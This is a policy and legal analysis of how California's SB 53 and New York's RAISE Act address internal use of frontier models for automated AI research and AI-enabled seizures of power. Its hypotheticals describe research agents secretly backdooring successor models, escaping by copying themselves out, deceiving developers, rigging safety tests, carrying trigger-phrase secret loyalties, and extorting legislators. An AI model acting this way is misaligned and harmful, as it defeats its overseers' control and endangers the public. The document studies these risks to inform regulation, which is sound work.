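SB 53 covers only some of the danger from automated AI research. A large frontier developer whose models do research inside the company must explain how it assesses and manages the catastrophic risk from that use, and must regularly send California a summary of its assessments. The duty clearly covers the risk that a research agent escapes and causes a disaster. It covers fast AI progress only if the developer can foresee that progress leading to one of the kinds of conduct listed in the law and to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses.

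Even a duty to assess internal use is unusual, because most AI rules apply when a company puts a product on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026) compared SB 53 and the RAISE Act with the EU AI Act and a federal bill in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, and found that the two state laws address internal use most explicitly. They explain that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Companies may also let these models do things that no customer's chatbot can, such as launch training runs or change the company's own code.

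### What the law requires

Whether the duty covers automated AI research depends mostly on four provisions in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which AGORA reproduces. Paragraphs (a)(4), (a)(7) and (a)(10) list topics that a frontier AI framework must cover, and subdivision (d) requires reports to the state.

Under (a)(4), the framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". This is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a review before a company uses a new model for research. Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively", which could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, or how far they rely on it. Suppose 30 researchers each run 100 copies of a new model around the clock for a month. The model would do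 more than two million hours of work, but a company that counts users could call this a small trial. Staff can also move gradually from testing a model to using it every day, without anyone making a decision that would prompt a review.

Paragraph (a)(7) concerns "internal or external parties" stealing or tampering with the weights of unreleased models. An employee is an internal party, but the statute leaves open whether an AI research agent is one. The EU's Code of Practice is clearer. According to METR's (2026) comparison of frontier AI laws, it treats a model that copies itself out of the company as an insider threat. In practice, access controls that stop an engineer from copying the weights should also stop most agents working with that engineer's permissions.

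The main provision is paragraph (a)(10), which requires the framework to describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The word "including" makes circumvention one example of a risk from internal use. Another is that an employee could use a helpful-only model to design a pathogen.

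These paragraphs do not prescribe a test or a safe level of risk. But the enacted text defines a framework as a set of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so a document that promised no assessment would be unlikely to qualify. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill less strictly, as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess these risks, which might suggest that a company could comply by admitting that it doesn't. A company must also follow the framework it publishes, and that obligation gives the law most of its force.

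Subdivision (d) requires the developer to provide a summary every three months of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing, without the office's consent. Subdivision (d) does not itself require an assessment, so a developer that commits to few assessments in its framework will have little to summarise.

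Section 22757.13 keeps the summaries confidential. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. The agency's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal for submitting them and repeats the statute's wording, but gives no guidance on what a summary should contain.

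Under the same section, reports of critical safety incidents must include whether the incident was associated with internal use. The kind of incident most relevant to research agents is deception of the developer, which is reportable even if nobody is hurt.

### New York's version

The bill that amended the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats all these provisions, with small changes that mostly strengthen them. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. METR reads New York's wording as requiring more detail, which seems right, although *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two laws' frameworks identical.

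New York's new office also has more control over the summaries. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement. The office may pass summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. SB 53 expressly allows California officials to forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but it does not mention forwarding internal-use summaries. California's Attorney General is the only official who can sue under SB 53, and it is unclear whether he would see a summary that revealed a broken promise, though his lawyers might count as people with a need to know.

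New York's yearly report can include anything its office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as it protects trade secrets and security, while California's covers only critical safety incidents that its office has reviewed. New York legislators could therefore learn in general terms what companies report about automated research, but California legislators might learn nothing about it.

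### From internal use to catastrophic risk

SB 53 doesn't define "internal use", but a company that has its own model design experiments and write training code is using it internally in any ordinary sense. The law has no exemption for research. If the company is a large frontier developer and the model is a frontier model, the duty in (a)(10) applies.

However, (a)(10) covers only catastrophic risk, so the harm threshold, the single-incident requirement and the harm categories still apply. The listed kinds of conduct do not include AI research, regardless of how quickly the model does it.

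The definition refers to the developer's use of "a frontier model" and then to an incident involving "a frontier model", without requiring the two to be the same, which favours broad coverage. A company's use of one model for research could therefore count as contributing to harm by another model that the first helped to build. Without this reading, (a)(10) would miss most of the danger of automated research, because the worst harm is likely to come from later, more capable models.

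The act also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes. Its findings name loss of control as a possible catastrophic risk and state that safety depends partly on due care in developing models, not only in deploying them. These provisions would help the state argue for a broad reading of vague words such as "extensively" or "incident", but a court could not use them to remove the harm threshold. A company facing a penalty would also object that it had no fair warning of an unusual reading.

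### Agents that sabotage a successor or escape

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warned about misaligned models working in a developer's own research pipeline. Newsom signed SB 53 five months later, and (a)(10) fits their warning well.

Suppose a research agent prepares training data for the next model and secretly uses it to give that model a tendency to attack hospital computers under certain conditions. The company releases the model, which later shuts down a hospital network without anyone directing it to, and 60 patients die.

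The argument for coverage is strong. The agent got around the company's oversight, which is the example (a)(10) gives. The new model carried out a cyberattack with no human supervision, and that single attack caused more deaths than the threshold. The company's use of the agent contributed to the harm because the new model would not otherwise have had the hidden tendency. Sabotage is also foreseeable, since researchers have planted hidden behaviours in models that survived safety training, and Anthropic names AI sabotage in its framework.

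A developer could argue that most sabotage would do far less than $1 billion in damage. An agent might spoil an experiment, or make a safety test pass when it should have failed. Even ruining a $400 million training run would cause a loss well below the threshold. Destroying more than $1 billion worth of the company's own models and data might qualify, because SB 53 does not specify whose property must be damaged. The developer could also argue that an agent doing bad work within its permissions has not evaded anyone's control. That is less convincing, because a company that cannot trust the result of an instruction has lost much of its control over the agent, but the statute does not define "control".

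The duty is harder to apply to accidental flaws. If an agent that slightly favours flattery unintentionally passes the trait on to a model it helps build, it has neither circumvented oversight nor evaded control. The developer would have to assess the flaw only if it could foreseeably lead the new model to do something listed in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

Escape is a simpler case, because an agent that copies itself to an outside server has evaded its developer's control, and the developer must assess whether the agent could then cause harm on the statutory scale. Since the attack on Hugging Face, any large developer would struggle to call an escape unforeseeable. The attack did too little damage to meet the threshold, but the duty to assess concerns what a future escape could do.

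If the developer discovers the hidden tendency before release, it may have to report it within 15 days as a case of deception. The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception would not apply, because the agent was doing its ordinary work. The clause depends on whether the agent's conduct shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that tries to corrupt its successor, and is capable of doing so, seems to meet that condition even if the attempt fails, though the developer could argue that catching the problem in time proves that its controls work.

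### Agents that work as instructed

In a different case, the agents follow every instruction. They do good research, and the company develops a model that can help a novice build a biological weapon 18 months sooner than it would have without them. After the company releases the model, someone uses it to kill 200 people.

On a literal reading, the research could count as a source of catastrophic risk, because the company used one frontier model to build another, the second gave expert-level help with a weapon, and a single attack caused the deaths. Bringing a danger forward can also materially contribute to it. Suppose that defences will be ready on the same date whatever the company does, and that until then a model with this ability creates a 2% yearly chance of an attack on the statutory scale. Having the model 18 months sooner then adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of such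 an attack, which is well above a trivial risk.

The best reply to the broad reading is that the new model creates the risk, and SB 53 already addresses that risk directly. The developer must assess the model's ability to help with weapons and review its safeguards before releasing it or using it extensively inside the company. If those safeguards fail, the fault lies in the decision to release the model, not in the research that produced it. The broad reading would also make almost any use of AI to write training code a possible catastrophic risk, which a developer could assess only by forecasting the progress of the whole technology. A court might well doubt that the legislature intended this, since its own committee called the law light-touch.

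A developer could probably satisfy the law by assessing the new model without considering how quickly it arrived. If the company's tests showed that the model was dangerous, the state would learn this, but not that hospitals and vaccine makers had 18 months less to prepare.

SB 53 clearly covers one danger in this case. Before release, the company's staff may use a version of the new model without its usual safeguards, and one of them might misuse it or give someone else access. The risk of a resulting attack would count as a catastrophic risk from internal use, even if the model obeyed its user.

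### Progress that outruns oversight

In the hardest case, a company depends on models that nobody has finished checking, though there has been no attack or escape. Suppose its agents produce a better research model every month, while a full safety review takes three months. Staff start using each model as soon as it is ready, so at any time some of the models in use have not been fully reviewed, although all of them appear to behave well.

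SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers risks that have not yet led to harm. Models that nobody has reviewed are more likely to have a dangerous flaw, and a developer can foresee that one of them might evade control. On this view, a backlog of unreviewed models is part of the catastrophic risk that the developer has to assess and manage.

But the backlog counts only because it makes a disaster more likely. Many people who worry about rapid automation also fear that nobody will understand the most important technology of the time well enough to steer it, even if no one dies in an identifiable event. SB 53 does not cover that loss of understanding. Its reference to a model "circumventing" oversight doesn't help much either, since the models in this case have only worked faster than human reviewers can check.

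The company's own framework may matter more than the definition. If the framework commits the company to finish a review before using a model extensively, the company breaks that commitment every month, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty without proving that any model was dangerous. If the framework allows the review to come afterwards, the same conduct may be lawful.

### What the state can learn and do

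SB 53 lets each developer define the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and these choices have been poor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. The median score was 16% for identifying risks and 17% for analysing them, although companies could have reached 47% and 39% by matching their peers' best practices. Some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. These policies predate SB 53's entry into force, so the scores don't measure the law's effects.

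A developer also decides when a change to its model matters. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools in February. By March its abilities may be very different, but the company can treat each change as too small to disclose. The quarterly summary should eventually reflect the changes if the company has made a new assessment, but three months is a long time when progress is fast.

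The public learns even less, because transparency reports are due only when a model is released to third parties. A company could use its best research model internally for a year without publishing a report. Its framework is public, but the framework describes procedures and does not have to include what the company found by following them.

The state receives summaries instead of test results or logs, and SB 53 provides no inspectors to check them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American regulators keep inspectors on site. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk has no exception for confidential documents, so it would cover a lie in a summary, but the state could enforce it only if someone discovered the lie.

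Employees are the most likely source of information about internal use. A large frontier developer must give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company, send monthly updates on its investigation to the person who reported, and normally share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. Illinois's yearly compliance audits will also cover the parts of a developer's framework on internal use, but as METR explains, they will not assess whether the models are safe.

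SB 53 gives the state no power to stop the research, even when a company truthfully reports alarming risks in its summary. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company fails to submit a document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A company that accurately reports a high risk and carries on has done none of these things. The Attorney General could ask a court for an order under other laws, as he has done in his case against OpenAI, but he would need grounds that those laws recognise.

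SB 53 does not require companies to set conditions for halting the development of a model, but some do so voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of twelve companies, lists such conditions among the common elements. If a large frontier developer puts one in its SB 53 framework, ignoring it violates state law.

### What developers have promised

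OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. The framework's processes apply to models OpenAI has released and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". This is narrower than (a)(10), which mentions circumvention only as an example. Read literally, it would not cover an employee who misused an internal model to design a weapon. OpenAI could respond that the framework's definition of risk includes the development, storage and use of models, and that the framework provides for approving internal use when the remaining risk is acceptable.

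OpenAI's newer framework treats AI self-improvement as one possible source of loss of control. Its three risk tiers for loss of control describe how well a model can work alone and avoid detection, and none depends on how much the model has sped up research. OpenAI's older, voluntary *Preparedness Framework* gives self-improvement more prominence, making it one of three tracked categories, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. When OpenAI published the newer framework, it described the older one as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

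Anthropic has made a similar division. When it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53, it listed cyberattacks, weapons, AI sabotage and loss of control as the risks covered. It has since added harmful manipulation, but automated research is not a separate item. Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of research is instead in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls voluntary and which provides for published risk reports and outside review of them. The METR review that questioned Anthropic's conclusions about automated research took place under this policy. SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to let anyone publish such a review.

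A company has a legal reason to keep two documents, because SB 53 penalises a large frontier developer for breaking its frontier AI framework but not for breaking its other policies. A misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk could still violate the law. Anthropic seems to consider automated AI research important enough for legislation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that in June 2026 the company's proposals for regulation listed AI that automates its own research and development as a category of catastrophic risk, separate from loss of control.

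Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deals most directly with automated research. The company argues that models that can do this research could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks, through misalignment, misuse or wider structural effects. That comes close to the scenario in which AI progress outpaces oversight. The framework sets two thresholds for research ability and another for models that might undermine human control. SB 53 makes these commitments binding only if the document serves as Google's framework under that law.

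| Developer | Threshold | What a model has done or can do |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Stealth and situational awareness | Understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that serious harm to human control cannot be ruled out |
| Google DeepMind | Research acceleration, level 1 | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |
| Google DeepMind | Research automation, level 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost |
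| OpenAI | Loss of control, tier 2 | Has about the impact of a human expert on long, complex tasks, and reliably evades many kinds of testing |
| OpenAI | Loss of control, tier 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |

When a model reaches either of Google DeepMind's research thresholds, the company requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before any "high-risk internal deployment". This check on internal use is stricter than anything SB 53 prescribes, but it does not apply to further development of the model. A model reaches the acceleration threshold only after progress has sped up, so the company depends on its early warnings to act sooner. For misuse such as help with weapons, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards only for external release, and relies on background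 checks and access restrictions to deal with misuse by its own staff. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the latest version as an improvement that still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

The policies Meta and xAI published in 2025, before SB 53 applied, were narrower. Meta's focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control, and xAI measured loss of control partly by how often a model lied in tests. Neither policy had a threshold for automated AI research like Google DeepMind's.

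Developers can also take precautions that their frameworks don't require. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after. By September, OpenAI required its Astra model to undergo an alignment test before wider internal use, and had introduced monitoring of everything the model did, including its written reasoning. This is the kind of review that (a)(4) addresses. OpenAI announced it as a safeguard for one model, and SB 53 would oblige the company to repeat it for others only if OpenAI added it to its framework.

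### The Midas Project's complaint

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The complaint concerned a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's framework sets out risk tiers for several kinds of danger, but the company had published no tier for any of these models. The Midas Project considered the omission most serious for loss of control, because OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category by that name.

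OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

The framework's wording gives OpenAI some support. In it, OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and does not expressly promise to publish a tier number for every model. OpenAI could also argue that its tests for self-improvement cover part of loss of control, since the framework lists self-improvement as a source of that risk. But loss of control in the framework also includes deception and evading shutdown, which a test of research ability does not measure. OpenAI also promises in the framework to document the results of its assessments in the reports that SB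 53 requires, and the law separately requires a summary of those results for each new model. If OpenAI assessed loss of control under its framework, it should have summarised what it found. If it did not, it needs to explain why an assessment was inappropriate or impracticable for its most capable models in a year when its agents had repeatedly escaped.

The wording of OpenAI's policy had also been disputed in February, when the Midas Project complained about the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without extra safeguards it believed the policy required. The disagreement was over whether those safeguards applied only to models with a certain degree of autonomy. Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, as saying that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous and that they did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas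 Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November relied on other laws, so it may not settle either dispute. Both disputes show a weakness in a law that enforces promises companies write for themselves. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." OpenAI's critics could accuse it of a violation because it had published specific tiers. If a company promised only to consider risks from internal research "as appropriate", a violation would be much harder to show, and SB 53 gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer that wording.

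## Do the laws reach concentration of power?

SB 53 relies on a company's leaders to say how dangerous their models are and to keep promises they wrote themselves. That is a weak safeguard if the danger comes from those leaders, or from a government that can give them orders. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover some violent seizures of power, mainly those in which an AI model acts with little supervision or acts against the people using it. They don't cover a bloodless coup, or a company that lawfully becomes too powerful for anyone to check.

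### Why rulers have needed other people

Nobody can run a country alone, so soldiers, officials and workers can stop a leader by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank would not pay him, and about 12 million workers went on strike. He gave up after four days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but lawmakers got in and voted 190 to 0 to end it. The Constitutional Court later found that the vote was quick partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

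Repression takes many people too. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers, in a country of 16 million. A government using AI models could read its citizens' messages and listen to their calls with a small fraction of that workforce.

A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to keep secret. If each helper has a 10% chance of exposing it, a plot with 20 helpers has about a 12% chance of staying secret, while one with three helpers has about a 73% chance. These numbers are only illustrative, because real plotters choose people they trust and one defection can prompt others.

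Filan's (2025) interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, also starts with how people stage coups without AI. The interview is about *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that describes three ways very capable AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

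The first is to replace people with AI systems that openly obey one leader. Soldiers swear to uphold a constitution and can refuse an illegal order, but a military AI system has whatever loyalties its makers and buyers give it. A president could insist that it obey the commander-in-chief in everything. He would not have to automate the whole army, since past coups have often succeeded with a few battalions while the other units waited to see who would win.

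An executive at an AI company could also give a model a secret loyalty, training it to behave normally until it received a signal and then to serve him. The model might pass its safety tests, and the armed forces, the civil service and rival companies might then use it. If it helped to build later models, it could train them to have the same loyalty.

Hidden behaviour can survive safety training, as it did in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. Finding it is possible but depends on access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. A defence ministry that buys a model as an online service would have much the same access as the fourth team, and the developer would be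 trying to deceive it.

The last mechanism is exclusive access to abilities such as superhuman hacking, weapons design or political strategy. A developer might gain such a lead through automated AI research. If it could run a million copies of its best model, an executive who diverted 1% of them would have 10,000 expert workers, and journalists could not interview any of them. Officials with sole access to a government's most capable models could gain the same advantage.

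In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argues that an attempted human coup could make a takeover by misaligned AI much easier. Plotters would have to trust AI systems to take power for them and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. If so, human coups also matter to people who worry mainly about AI escaping human control.

### The slower economic route

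A few companies could also become too powerful to check without anyone planning it. Workers receive roughly 60% of US national income. If AI did half of their work and its suppliers charged a third of the wages it replaced, those suppliers would take in a tenth of national income, or about $3 trillion a year. One per cent of that is almost twice the roughly $16 billion spent on the 2024 federal elections. The companies could also threaten to withdraw services that hospitals, banks and the army could no longer do without.

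High costs already keep the field small. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public discloses $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

The companies are also financially entangled. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) examines the industry's circular financing, in which large technology companies invest in AI companies that then buy the investors' chips and cloud services. It warns that people who own no AI shares would still bear some of the risk of a downturn. A government might therefore hesitate to discipline a company whose failure would damage many people's pensions.

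### Reasons for doubt

Competition is the main obstacle to the economic route. If several companies sell similar models, prices fall and most of the gain goes to their customers. The industry looked competitive in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating margin of 11%, far below a monopolist's. A rapidly growing technical lead could end this competition. Competition also offers less protection against a president who buys obedient systems from whichever company will sell them, and none if one government controls all the suppliers.

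Open models make exclusive access harder to maintain. However, they lag behind the best closed models, and a group with a few months' lead and far more chips could still have a decisive advantage. Open models also help small groups of plotters, who can download a model and remove its safeguards.

Institutions also still resist. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The ruling is good evidence that courts can restrain a government that punishes an AI company. But courts depend on officials to obey their rulings, and a leader with an AI workforce would need fewer officials.

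AI models could restore some of the check by refusing to help. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) notes that seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people, and it directs Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate ones, even if Anthropic asks. Such refusals would be a real obstacle for a plotter who had only the public version of Claude, but less of one for someone inside the company with access to a version trained to comply with any request.

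Perhaps the best reason for doubt is that present AI cannot replace an army. Davidson and his co-authors write about systems that outperform people across a much wider range of tasks. There is also little direct evidence to assess. The survey of AI risks by Bengio and colleagues has no separate chapter on concentration of power, although India's technology minister mentions it in a foreword. But hacking, surveillance and office work require no robots. Governments also keep military equipment for decades, so a rule about which orders military AI may obey would have to come before it enters service.

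### Lawful surveillance

Suppose a US president uses a frontier model to read every American's messages, identify the opposition's organisers and predict which officials will leak. Suppose also that Congress has authorised the programme and the courts have upheld it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to assess this risk, because both exclude lawful activity of the federal government.

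The programme would fall outside the definition even without that exclusion, because surveillance causes no deaths or property damage and isn't one of the harm categories. The same would be true if a state governor or a foreign ruler ran the programme, although the exclusion would not apply to them.

The exclusion matters only if the government's conduct would otherwise count. Suppose a military model, acting unsupervised, disables an enemy's power grid and causes $2 billion in damage. This cyberattack exceeds the harm threshold, but it is excluded if it is lawful. The same is true if a government laboratory uses a model's expert help to design a nuclear warhead.

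A developer may also be unable to tell whether a federal programme is lawful. The National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years under secret court orders. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. A company assessing a similar programme today would have to predict how a court would rule, probably without seeing the government's legal reasoning.

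A less prominent clause in each law widens the gap. Under SB 53's closing provisions, which AGORA reproduces, the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract might override a duty to publish. The RAISE Act has no such exception, but the New York State Senate's text defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental organisation, and only a person can be a frontier developer. A public agency that trained its own frontier model would therefore have no duties under the act.

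### The June 2026 withdrawal

The federal government has shown that it can take a frontier model off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

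The withdrawal can be read as a check on private power, because an elected government stopped a company from deciding alone who could use a very capable technology. The interruption lasted less than three weeks. If a developer built a model that could help it overthrow a government, officials would need to act at least this quickly.

But the power to withdraw a model also lets an administration reward cooperative companies and punish others. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, from the news site The Information, reported that the administration was still withholding information about the framework in November. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether officials are applying one standard to all companies. Early access could also give officials a mild form of the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors describe. A thirty-day lead is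 short, but it becomes more valuable if models improve faster.

SB 53 would reveal almost nothing about this relationship. A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it gives a model to an agency mainly for testing. It also doesn't have to tell California if federal officials asked it to delay, restrict or withdraw a model.

### A coup that people direct

In a hypothetical case, a president who has lost an election orders drones controlled by a frontier model to keep the legislature from meeting, and the drones kill 80 people. The order is unlawful, so the exclusion for lawful federal activity does not apply. The 80 deaths in a single incident meet the harm threshold, so coverage depends on whether the killings fall within the category for crimes that a model commits without meaningful human supervision.

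If officers watch the video and approve each shot, the killings fall outside that category. If the president gives one order to clear a building and the drones choose their own targets, the killings probably fall within it, because a general order is not supervision of each killing. The definition therefore works better for AI-enabled coups than it first appears to. Such coups are dangerous because nobody is in a position to refuse orders, and without those people the model also acts unsupervised. It still seems perverse that a developer has less to assess when the plotters supervise their weapons carefully.

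Many coups kill almost nobody. Thailand's army took power in 2014 without bloodshed, and plotters with far better technology might have even less need for violence. Suppose instead that an unsupervised model gathers compromising information on 40 legislators and threatens to publish it unless they vote to postpone an election. This is on the list of covered conduct, because extortion in California includes using fear to obtain an official act from a public officer. But without casualties or lost property, the risk would not count, even though the country might lose its democracy.

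Stolen models are a partial exception. If plotters steal or alter a model's weights and someone is hurt as a result, the developer must report the incident, no matter how closely the plotters supervised the model. But the duty arises after the coup has begun, when a report to the Office of Emergency Services may do little good.

### A model with a secret loyalty

In another case, an AI company's chief executive and two engineers secretly train a model to obey him when it receives a certain phrase. The company sells the model to a defence ministry. A year later the chief executive sends the phrase, and the model locks out the ministry's officers and uses the ministry's drones to attack a garrison, killing 70 soldiers.

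The question is whether the model has evaded "the control of its frontier developer or user". It is unclear whether a model that obeys the chief executive has done so, because the developer is the company. Courts generally treat what senior officers do in their jobs as the company's own acts. They often make an exception for an officer who acts entirely against the company's interests, but may not do so if the officer dominates the company so completely that nobody else could have intervened. On that approach, the argument that the model evaded the company's control weakens as the chief executive's power over the company grows.

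The words "or user" resolve most of this difficulty. The ministry was using the model and lost control of it, so the attack should count as evading control, whatever the chief executive intended. The duty to assess the risk also applies before anyone sends the phrase. The laws therefore cover secret loyalties better than any other form of concentrated power, at least when those loyalties could lead to mass casualties.

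The incident-reporting rules are narrower, because their deception clause covers a model that deceives its developer but not one that deceives only its user. A model that hid its loyalty from the company's safety tests could arguably qualify if the board knew nothing of the plot. If the whole leadership was involved, the clause would not apply, because nobody at the developer would be deceived.

Secretly training a loyalty into a model is also clearly the kind of insider tampering that a developer's framework must address. A rule that two people from separate teams must approve every change to the weights would make this harder. The statute doesn't require such a rule, and a chief executive could try to authorise the change himself.

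An employee might expose the plot through SB 53's whistleblower channels. When the company shares internal reports with its leadership each quarter, it need not show a report to an officer or director accused in it. But the statute doesn't assign anyone to investigate a chief executive, and the two engineers who carried out the training may not count as the safety staff it protects.

### Who controls the company

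How easily one group could misuse a developer's models depends partly on who can overrule it. Anthropic became a public company on 19 November 2026, and its share structure gives public shareholders little say. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic first had to ask its existing shareholders to approve this structure. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the main classes of shares in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

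| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | At most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |

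Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Judging by the size of another holding in the filing, the seven together own about a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote.

Supporters usually argue that such a structure protects long-term research from investors who want quick profits, while critics object that it gives a few people too much authority over safety and acceptable uses. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) makes both points. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, so the structure is not unique.

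Anthropic's version also has unusual limits. The Class F vote follows the split among Class A votes if most of the founders cannot agree on how to cast it. It expires after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. The trust, whose members include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, chooses most of the directors. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he considers the trust a good governance body but not one focused on AI safety.

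Formal authority may not be enough anyway. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The employees could reverse the decision because the company was worth little without them. If AI systems did most of the research, employees' threats to resign would have less effect, whether they wanted to keep an executive or remove one.

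SB 53 does not require a developer to disclose who controls it. The RAISE Act does, but its rule is looser for publicly traded developers. A privately held developer must give New York's new office the names of everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded one must name only those with an interest of 50% or more. Anthropic listed its shares six weeks before the law takes effect, so the looser rule will apply to it.

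The law does not define "interest", so it is unclear whether Anthropic must even name the founders' company. Class F shares carry most of the votes but no economic rights. If "interest" means a share of Anthropic's value, Anthropic might have no owners to report, even though seven people can decide most shareholder votes.

### Dominance without violence

Suppose a developer builds the best model, businesses switch to it, and rivals close. After ten years, without physically harming anyone or stealing anything, the company supplies most of the country's office work and funds much of its politics.

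This meets none of the definition's requirements for harm. Competitors' shareholders might lose hundreds of billions of dollars, but lost equity does not count. Workers who lose their jobs lose future wages, which are not property in the ordinary sense. There is no single incident, and selling a better product is not one of the harm categories. The company would still have to assess whether its models could help with weapons or escape control, and it could truthfully report that the models were safe in both respects.

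### What the disclosures could still reveal

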